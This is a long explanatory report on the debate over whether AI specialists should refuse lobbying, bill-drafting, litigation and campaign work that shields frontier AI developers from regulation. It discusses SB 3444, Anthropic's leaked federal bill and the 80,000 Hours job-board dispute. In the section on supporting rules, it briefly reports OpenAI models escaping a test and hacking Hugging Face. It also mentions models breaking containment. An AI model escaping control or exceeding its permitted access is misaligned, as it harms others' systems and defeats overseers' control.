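# Should AI specialists refuse work that protects AI companies from regulation?

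## What work protects AI companies from regulation?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three US states have passed binding safety rules for such companies, and Congress is considering federal ones. The companies employ lobbyists, lawyers, communications staff and researchers to influence the rules. Some AI researchers, campaigners and career advisers argue that qualified people should refuse these jobs when the work helps a company escape regulation. Others reply that people can do more good inside the companies than outside them.

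This report uses "shielding work" to mean paid work whose main effect is to help an AI company avoid, weaken, delay or pre-empt binding rules. The definition is based on effect rather than job title because the same lobbyist may oppose one bill in March and support another in May.

### The rules at stake

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose risks and protect whistleblowers (Ticong, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, 2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. In July 2026, Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires outside safety audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May, according to *Pritzker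 signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It included a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, Roll Call reported. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a step that the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate text on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

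Companies have commercial reasons to want such rules changed. Federal requirements could cut profits if they slow the release of models or force changes to products. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies also want to avoid the cost of following different rules in different states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the case that one national baseline would support innovation and make regulation less fragmented.

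Anthropic also has its own reason to fear giving officials wide discretion. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### The instruments and the jobs behind them

Lobbying is the direct persuasion of legislators and officials, and government-affairs staff do most of it. They meet legislators and their aides, send letters, propose amendments and, late in the process, ask a governor to sign or veto a bill. A critical chronology by the blogger jeanne-s gives two cases from OpenAI. In 2022, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system and should be exempt from the stricter duties. In 2024 it lobbied California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, a bill that would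 have required safety tests and let the state's attorney general sue. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

A company can also write the bill. Its draft sets the definitions, thresholds and burdens of proof before public debate begins, so legislators who amend it start from the drafter's choices. Lawyers and policy researchers inside and outside companies do this work. The policy analyst Dean Ball, for example, wrote a model federal statute and objected in its opening findings to a "patchwork" of state rules on the design, training and release of models.

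Pre-emption is often the most valuable clause in such a draft. It blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, so a few lines of federal law can cancel duties that several legislatures negotiated separately. The wording of the Great American AI Act could have pre-empted three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). How much such a clause protects companies depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, thought the same draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because its pre-emption was so broad (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

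A liability shield protects a company in court, either by exempting it from lawsuits or penalties over certain harms or by requiring injured people to prove more. Lawyers draft it and government-affairs staff promote it.

Campaign money influences who writes the rules. It usually goes through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs employ strategists, pollsters and advertising buyers. AI executives mostly take part as founders or donors.

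Litigation usually begins after a law has passed. A company or trade group asks a court to strike down or suspend the law, arguing, for instance, that a state rule unduly burdens interstate commerce, an objection that also appears in Ball's findings. Company lawyers also defend against lawsuits, and technical staff may serve as expert witnesses. According to a post quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

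Lobbyists and lawyers use arguments that come from research and public messaging. OpenAI's claim about GPT-3 was partly a technical judgement, and such claims rely on measurements by staff who may never have met a legislator. Communications staff and contractors try to shape public opinion. In 2026, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Their client was Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. The journalist Taylor Lorenz received one of these offers and exposed the campaign, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

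### A liability shield in Illinois: SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate on 4 February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the company's support, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26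 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

Under SB 3444, a developer escapes liability for catastrophic harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a transparency report at release. Suppose a developer tests a model carelessly and the model then helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 300 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could sue over the careless tests. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove recklessness or intent, or show that the developer had not published the required documents or had broken its own protocol. If the weapon had killed 40 people and done little damage to property, the ordinary rules would still apply, because the bill's protection covers only catastrophic harm.

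The conditions for immunity are light. The developer writes its own protocol and may redact it. It need not meet the publication conditions for a model that it doesn't expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The act sets no penalty and makes no official responsible for checking the protocol, and it would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Technical staff would produce most of the safety protocol and the transparency report, so their ordinary work would become a condition of the company's immunity.

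Two law professors whom Munis interviewed objected to the standard of fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said it was "pretty indefensible" to grant near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. Anthropic also opposed the bill, which its head of state relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

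SB 3444 never reached a vote. The bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists a series of deadline extensions and then the bill's return to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. A bill in that position is stalled but remains formally pending until the assembly's term ends.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would require developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and assess the companies. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent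 risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Most of the criticism concerned the power to stop a model. CNA, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, between them give these terms:

| Element | Terms in the leaked draft |
|---|---|
| Who may seek an order | The Commerce Secretary; no other federal department, agency or officer may suspend a model |
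| Court | The US District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Threshold | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Source of the risk | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control |
| Proof | A specific account of how and when the model could cause the harm, and proof that no less restrictive measure would work |
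| Role of the judge | To decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public |
| Duration | 45 days, after which the government must prove the whole case again |

The draft would also bar states from requiring third-party evaluation, incident reports or public disclosure of risks. That would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that states would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights.

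Another clause covers states' power to suspend a model, by statute, regulation or court order, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim reads it as a ban on such suspensions. Wiblin noticed that the leaked text never connects the clause to the section that pre-empts state law, so states would keep the power under the draft as written. He finds it hard to see why the clause is there unless Anthropic meant to remove that power. The eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court for broadly this kind of order, so the clause's wording has some practical importance.

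Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would leave the public less protected against catastrophe than existing law does, because it would require the judge to consider the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas FRONTIER sets standards and requires licences, and it would never allow the Commerce Department to set its own safety standards. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to FRONTIER's, but he also thought it was weaker overall.

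Anthropic's fullest defence came from Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, in a statement that thezvi reproduced at length. Cimino said the draft put into legal language a framework the company had published in June, but left out some things Anthropic would like in law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard and guard against abuse, but the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The draft would leave export controls, other national-security powers and state common law on liability in place. It would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as the model's release, and it would require a report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems.

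He also said that the thresholds came from California law. The numbers match, but the draft uses them for a different purpose. State law uses them to help define the risks that a developer must assess and disclose, and Anthropic's own June framework, which follows that law, refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk. The draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene, and it requires the risk to be imminent. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would clearly qualify. The 50-person threshold limits one federal power and gives no immunity from lawsuits. Some attacks misdescribe it, such as Zeteo's claim that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people.

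Fear of a hostile administration explains part of the design. Bullock granted that someone who distrusted the president might reasonably limit the shutdown power, since it is among the easiest to use against a company that is out of favour. But that fear does not explain the treatment of the states, because a state that could act on its own would be a safeguard if the federal government misused or neglected its powers. Wiblin suggested leaving the power with states such as California for now, or at least letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

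The pre-emption clauses are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. In June the company said that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In thezvi's judgement, the draft falls short of that framework.

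Anthropic has promised to rewrite the pre-emption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin later reported finding no offer to let states halt training or deployment themselves. The draft was still a discussion text when it leaked, and Congress was out of session until after the November midterm elections.

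### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future (LTF) is the main super PAC on the industry's side. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Obsolete, it grew out of conversations in 2025 between OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, and Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lehane helped set up the group and says he has no part in its daily decisions.

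Reuters, relying partly on federal election records, counts $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million but backed out, according to a September 2026 New York Times report that Reuters cites. That pledge probably explains why jeanne-s credits the couple with $50 million.

LTF says it wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework" and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It is spending millions on at least 48 House and Senate races. The candidates it backs include Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who supports pre-emption of state AI laws. It has also spent against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress as an advocate of AI safeguards.

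OpenAI denies that LTF acts for it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs LTF nor has visibility into its operations. Some OpenAI staff have publicly objected when people equate the two. But Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely describe LTF's wishes as what OpenAI wants. Although this is one insider's impression, it suggests that an executive's donation can influence legislators in a company's favour even if the company gives nothing.

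In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI regulation, and said it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while governments made policy (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Anthropic's donations had reached at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters, which describes the group as opposed to federal pre-emption. In the same month Anthropic's own draft, which contains pre-emption clauses, became public. Cimino answers that the company has always accepted narrow pre-emption in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

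### Opposing rules, softening them and supporting them

Hardly any company argues for no rules at all, and even LTF asks for a national framework. The closest thing to outright opposition is removing rules without replacing them. President Trump's 2025 executive order against state AI laws is an example because, as Gold pointed out, the single national policy it favoured did not yet exist. Lobbying for a veto can have the same result when no substitute is ready.

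Much of the disputed work is meant to win weaker rules or ones the companies prefer, as with SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft. But the same companies, and sometimes the same departments, also support strict rules. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom in favour of SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. That month it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It made the request after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Before that summer, jeanne-s claimed that OpenAI resists every binding rule once it becomes concrete, and this record counts against that claim. Companies can also draw suspicion for supporting regulation. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", the use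 of rules to serve the company that asks for them.

The middle group is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on what the work is compared with. Compared with having no AI law, Anthropic's draft adds audits, incident reports and a power to halt models. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on licensing and enforcement, and where the three state laws already apply, it would remove duties that developers now have. Parts of the same text can also have different effects. A lawyer who worked only on the evaluators' access to information strengthened outside scrutiny of the companies, while a colleague who wrote the pre-emption clause helped shield them from regulation.

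## Who has called on specialists to refuse, and what do they ask?

Most of the public calls come from people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and were written for others who share that fear. Many of these people belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. They argued mainly on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the same movement, runs a job board, so the early dispute was largely about whether it should advertise jobs at AI companies. Critics wanted it to stop, which is a smaller request than asking people to turn the jobs down.

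### The 80,000 Hours job board

In 2023 a critic wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic vacancies listed under AI safety on its job board. 80,000 Hours described the board's jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and it did not warn applicants about the companies' conduct. Nine months later the critic published the letter, adding that some of the jobs looked like "policy lobbying roles or engineering support roles".

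The letter listed jobs for an IT support engineer and a software engineer at OpenAI, and for a product manager and a prompt engineer at Anthropic. None of its examples was a lobbying job, but the critic suspected in the letter that companies would use their alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) to look safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for an engineer on OpenAI's human-data team, because the job looked more focused on making models powerful than it had when first posted. The critic said little else changed, and went on to argue that nobody should promote these companies as places to work.

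80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, a compilation of interviews, describes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as against working at AI companies "except in some safety roles". In a 2024 interview, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the organisation's guidelines on jobs at AI companies were "very wrong".

On 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked 80,000 Hours and similar services to drop every OpenAI vacancy. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, delivered far less, and disbanded the team when its leader left. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Former board member Helen Toner had said that chief executive Sam Altman misled the board, and several former employees had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety.

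Raemon brought up lobbying only when discussing how OpenAI might regain trust, not as one of these reasons. In Raemon's view, a new safety team or commitment would not be enough, because the company might be luring more people in for "safety-washing / regulatory capture reasons". Safety-washing means using safety work or staff to make a company look more careful than it is. Raemon would have counted Altman's departure, but not an apology from him, as real evidence of change.

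Raemon's proposal to remove OpenAI's jobs from a job board left individuals free to join the company. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there if they arrived with a clear plan and could keep their own judgement, but thought a job board was a poor way to find them. Raemon also wanted Anthropic's jobs removed, though the case for that seemed less clear.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. The board existed to help people work on important problems or build skills, contacts and credentials that would make their later work more effective. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes thought security jobs were worth doing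 even at a reckless company, because it was better for the world if its models didn't leak.

That rule would have kept any OpenAI lobbying job off the board, along with most of the company's engineering jobs. Barnes justified the rule by citing his doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety and did not mention its influence on legislation.

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job, and estimated a 60% chance that one advertised alignment job was really work on making models more capable. Barnes answered that he judged jobs by team and didn't expect the teams' descriptions of themselves to be outright lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. Raemon thought OpenAI's broken promise on computing power showed how little its written statements could be trusted.

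Barnes did change the warnings. By 5 July each OpenAI listing carried a note that 80,000 Hours did not necessarily recommend other jobs at the company. About a month later the note described particular OpenAI positions as "posted" rather than "recommended" by 80,000 Hours, and mentioned concerns about the company's treatment of staff. For all three frontier companies on the board, the wording of a link about working there changed from "considerations" to "concerns about doing harm".

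Other participants disagreed about how far to go. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested dividing the board into two sections, one for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for every job that might do good. A commenter called Elizabeth asked who could do valuable safety work at OpenAI but would need a job board to learn that it was hiring. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, drafted a much harsher warning that compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does, and advised against every role there outside computer security and safety. He thought the draft was a little too "edgy" to use unedited. Another participant wanted the whole EA movement to treat any work in the AI industry as shameful, and one organiser considered boycotting 80,000 Hours itself.

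### Appeals to quit

Other writers addressed employees directly. One of the bluntest appeals, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, tells staff at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Meta and similar companies to resign that day, and includes a resignation email for them to copy. It argues that the technology will end in catastrophe and that employees already know it. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, as someone the public would remember as an early hero.

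A reader who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% still objected to the call to resign. The reader argued that a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger, so humanity might be safer if worried staff stayed until many of them could demand a pause together. The author then proposed a strike to make companies move from capability research to alignment, and later a union. A strike is a considerably different request from resignation, because strikers keep their jobs and can bargain with their employer.

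A later essay, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, advises engineers never to join a frontier AI company, even for a safety job. Its author believes that these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that most of their safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling". Some of that work also improves products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour, helped make chatbots marketable.

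The same essay recommends other employers. Engineers interested in policy could apply to research organisations such as RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or to the government standards agency NIST. Those who prefer technical work could try METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research, which test models or study how to control them. These suggestions make it the most practical of the appeals for someone choosing a career.

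A sharp public argument over quitting began on 9 April 2025, when Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told everyone at a frontier company to "wake up and quit", including those who had joined to influence it. Holly Elmore belongs to PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. In 2016 she had favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. She thought the success of ChatGPT had ended that possibility, because the companies now had a valuable product and were racing one another.

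Elmore was more concerned about what the jobs did to the people who took them than about what those people did for the companies. In her view, employees kept quiet about the dangers because they had signed confidentiality agreements or wanted to get on with their colleagues, and outsiders kept quiet because they hoped to be hired. When a reader asked what would happen if EA members left en masse, she replied that "almost nothing would change at the labs". She expected the benefit to come from a movement that could speak more clearly and build outside pressure for regulation. Her proposal therefore does not rely on making recruitment harder, which is how an effective talent boycott (an organised or informal refusal to work for an employer) normally harms the employer.

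The replies were mostly critical. Cotton-Barratt called the advice "at minimum overstated" and probably harmful if people took it literally. He had not seen the corruption she described as inevitable, and he thought working at a frontier company for a time could give someone more authority to speak about the risks. He thought her argument showed that some people in the movement should keep their distance from the companies, but not that everyone should. Another commenter, calebp, listed reasons to consider such jobs, including well-resourced safety research and the chance to warn governments. Jason, who took no side, thought people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement. He suggested that those who join anyway should live on much less than their salary, keep friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave.

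Votes on the forum, a rough measure, suggest that even people unusually worried about AI much prefer removing one company's advertisements to telling everyone to quit. Raemon's proposal had a net score of 266, while Elmore's post had 2 and Cotton-Barratt's reply to it had 52. Tone probably explains some of the gap, since Cotton-Barratt objected to Elmore's rhetoric as well as her conclusion.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

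In 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, urged Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to their chief executive, Dario Amodei, on politics. Lobbying was central to his argument. He claimed that the company had lobbied against regulation, including laws that would have required safety policies like those it had adopted voluntarily, and had mostly failed to support California's SB 1047. He also claimed that, whatever Anthropic said in public, its lobbyists told officials much the same about extinction risk as OpenAI's did. When asked for details of one such conversation, he declined because they would identify his source, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

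In late November 2025 Samin published a long essay arguing that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the EA Forum, the essay's main accusations were that Anthropic's leaders had broken or quietly weakened safety commitments, misled people with a stake in the company and lobbied against strong regulation. Samin thought the company kept up its reputation for safety partly because it needed to attract and keep staff who cared about safety. He had similarly argued that many people once joined OpenAI because of its non-profit structure.

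Samin's requests were more moderate than his accusations. He asked people considering a non-safety job at Anthropic to weigh the evidence and decide whether its leaders deserved their trust. He asked current employees to seriously consider either stopping work that makes AI more capable or pressing for stronger governance. Although he complained about lobbying, he appealed mainly to technical staff and did not specifically ask Anthropic's lobbyists to stop. If the company depends on engineers who believe in its mission, those engineers may have more power over its lobbying than the lobbyists do, provided they are willing to use it.

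The lobbying charge was incomplete when the essay appeared, because Anthropic had already backed SB 53. The federal draft that leaked in October 2026 later gave the charge new support.

Samin's critics objected to his method as well as his conclusions. One, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, said the essay mixed evidence with inference and set no standard for comparing Anthropic with other companies. Another thought it "extremely implausible" that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff. An OpenAI employee rejected the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were untrustworthy and said their leaders had shifted because circumstances changed.

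In the discussion of Samin's earlier posts, one commenter sketched a defence that he believed some influential Anthropic employees accept. He supposed, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds superhuman AI and 30% if another company does. Anthropic might then reduce the danger by staying at the frontier, even if its work speeds up the race. Samin replied that anyone who believed this should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop every company, including Anthropic.

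In late 2026, Anthropic's leadership gave its most direct response to criticism of its lobbying, over the draft federal bill. Cimino defended the text at length. Wiblin reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Wiblin thinks the disagreement is about more than communication.

### The calls of 2026

By September 2026, 80,000 Hours was doing much more than putting warnings on job listings. Its page *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, gives career advice to staff at any frontier company, including those in policy jobs. It urges them to use expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", but does not tell them to resign. Two of its three examples are people who left OpenAI: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo,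 who founded a forecasting organisation. The third concerns current employees who objected to OpenAI's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments from the company. A separate career review by 80,000 Hours gives its arguments for and against working at a frontier company.

AI company employees have also made demands. In July about a thousand workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). After the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September, some staff urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) also describes a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that organises inside the companies for stronger safeguards. These campaigns are meant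 to change what governments and executives do, and they do not require anyone to refuse work. By contrast, academics who declined jobs at AI companies have written about that choice in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

In late 2026 Wiblin asked for a broader effort to hold the companies to account. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit and speak in public, while journalists, experts and campaigners apply pressure from outside. He thinks this can work partly because many employees want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He thinks governments will often be too slow to act.

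Wiblin asked people at Anthropic to tell the company that its draft federal bill is a bad proposal and that it should stop promoting it. He expected the policy team to offer something more balanced if staff kept up the pressure. He also complained that Anthropic had circulated the draft privately, which made it very hard for staff to object in time.

### Three different demands

The calls differ in what they want people to refuse, and several allow exceptions.

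| Demand | Who makes it | Scope and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only shielding work | None of these writers by itself | Wiblin comes closest, but asks Anthropic staff to oppose one bill and does not ask its drafters to refuse the work |
| Refuse a particular company | Raemon, on OpenAI | Addressed to job boards; some individuals may still join |
| | Samin, on Anthropic | Employees should consider stopping capability work or press for better governance; safety jobs are largely outside the appeal |
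| Refuse all frontier developers | Elmore | No exception for safety staff |
| | *Do you work at an AI lab?* | Quit, or else strike or unionise |
| | *Several promising software engineers have asked me* | No exception for safety jobs |
| | Mowshowitz | Some safety roles are acceptable |

80,000 Hours makes none of these demands. Habryka's draft warning belongs with the refusals to work for a particular company, but it also distinguishes between types of job, as a narrow refusal would. It separates security and safety work from everything else, so he would discourage both lobbying and product engineering at OpenAI.

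These writers probably don't make the narrow demand because they mostly fear the technology itself. To someone who thinks training a more powerful model could kill everyone, the engineers who train it matter more than the lawyer who drafts a pre-emption clause. Such a person would see lobbying mainly as evidence of a company's character. The audience may be another reason, since EA forums and the 80,000 Hours job board reach many researchers and engineers but probably few professional lobbyists.

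Refusing to work for any frontier developer would not rule out all work that protects AI companies from regulation, because some of it is done by organizations that don't train frontier models. Someone could turn down OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and still write advertisements for Leading the Future, recruit influencers for Build American AI, or work at a law firm that challenges state AI laws on a developer's behalf.

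## Does the argument for refusing hold?

None of these writers sets out a step-by-step argument against taking shielding work in particular. Pieced together from what they say, it has four premises:

1. The rule in question would reduce serious harm.
2. The work makes the rule less likely to pass, or weaker if it does.
3. When a qualified person refuses the job, less of that work gets done.
4. The person gives up nothing more valuable by refusing.

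If all four premises are true of a job, anyone who cares about the harm has good reason to turn it down. The argument doesn't settle whether to work for OpenAI or Anthropic in general, because the premises can be true of one job and false of another at the same company. Two other arguments for refusing, from complicity and from stigma, can hold even if someone else would do the work just as well.

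### Would the rule reduce serious harm?

Some people oppose a bill because they want a stronger one. Opponents of Illinois's SB 3444 were trying to stop a liability shield, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Opposition from the industry's side can also be sincere and is sometimes correct. It usually rests on one or more of five reasons.

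**Conflicting state laws.** At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He also feared that states would define AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's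 own assumptions.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied on the same panel that Congress could write the strongest state protections into federal law. Courts would then settle any direct conflict between federal and state requirements, as usual. In November Representative Trahan proposed a similar approach, called "floor preemption," for the FRONTIER Act. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The National Governors Association also wants states to keep authority over how people use AI, while the federal government oversees national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

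A floor would not give companies the single rulebook they want, because they would still have to follow any stricter state law. But Schruers's clearest example of conflicting laws is about age checks and personal data. Duties to publish a safety framework or report an incident rarely contradict one another, and a company that meets the strictest version will usually meet the others. The complaint about conflicting laws is therefore weaker against safety rules for frontier developers than against consumer laws.

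**Cost to small firms.** Schruers said that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. That is a reasonable objection to a broad law covering everyone who builds or uses AI. It is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and to SB 53, which is aimed at large developers. Small firms might still pay indirectly if those developers passed on their costs.

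**Competition with China.** If rules slow American companies, Chinese ones may overtake them, and the most capable systems would then come from companies that answer to Beijing. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* page summarises two replies. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents the organisation's videos, says China's best models are only six months behind America's. She attributes much of their progress to American chips, which Chinese companies smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres, and to copying American models. The US government could tackle these problems with powers it already has. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks American regulation would send Beijing a "costly signal" that Washington takes the risks seriously.

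Neither reply shows that regulation has no drawbacks. If the lead were six months, a law that delayed every release by three months would matter, but a duty to report incidents would hardly slow anyone down. Some rules would even protect the lead, such as a requirement to secure a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) against theft.

**Badly drafted bills.** Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Opponents can cite the replacement as evidence that the original was badly drafted. But EPIC said that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may therefore have repaired a faulty law or weakened a useful one under pressure. An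 employer who objects only to a bill's drafting should be willing to support a corrected version.

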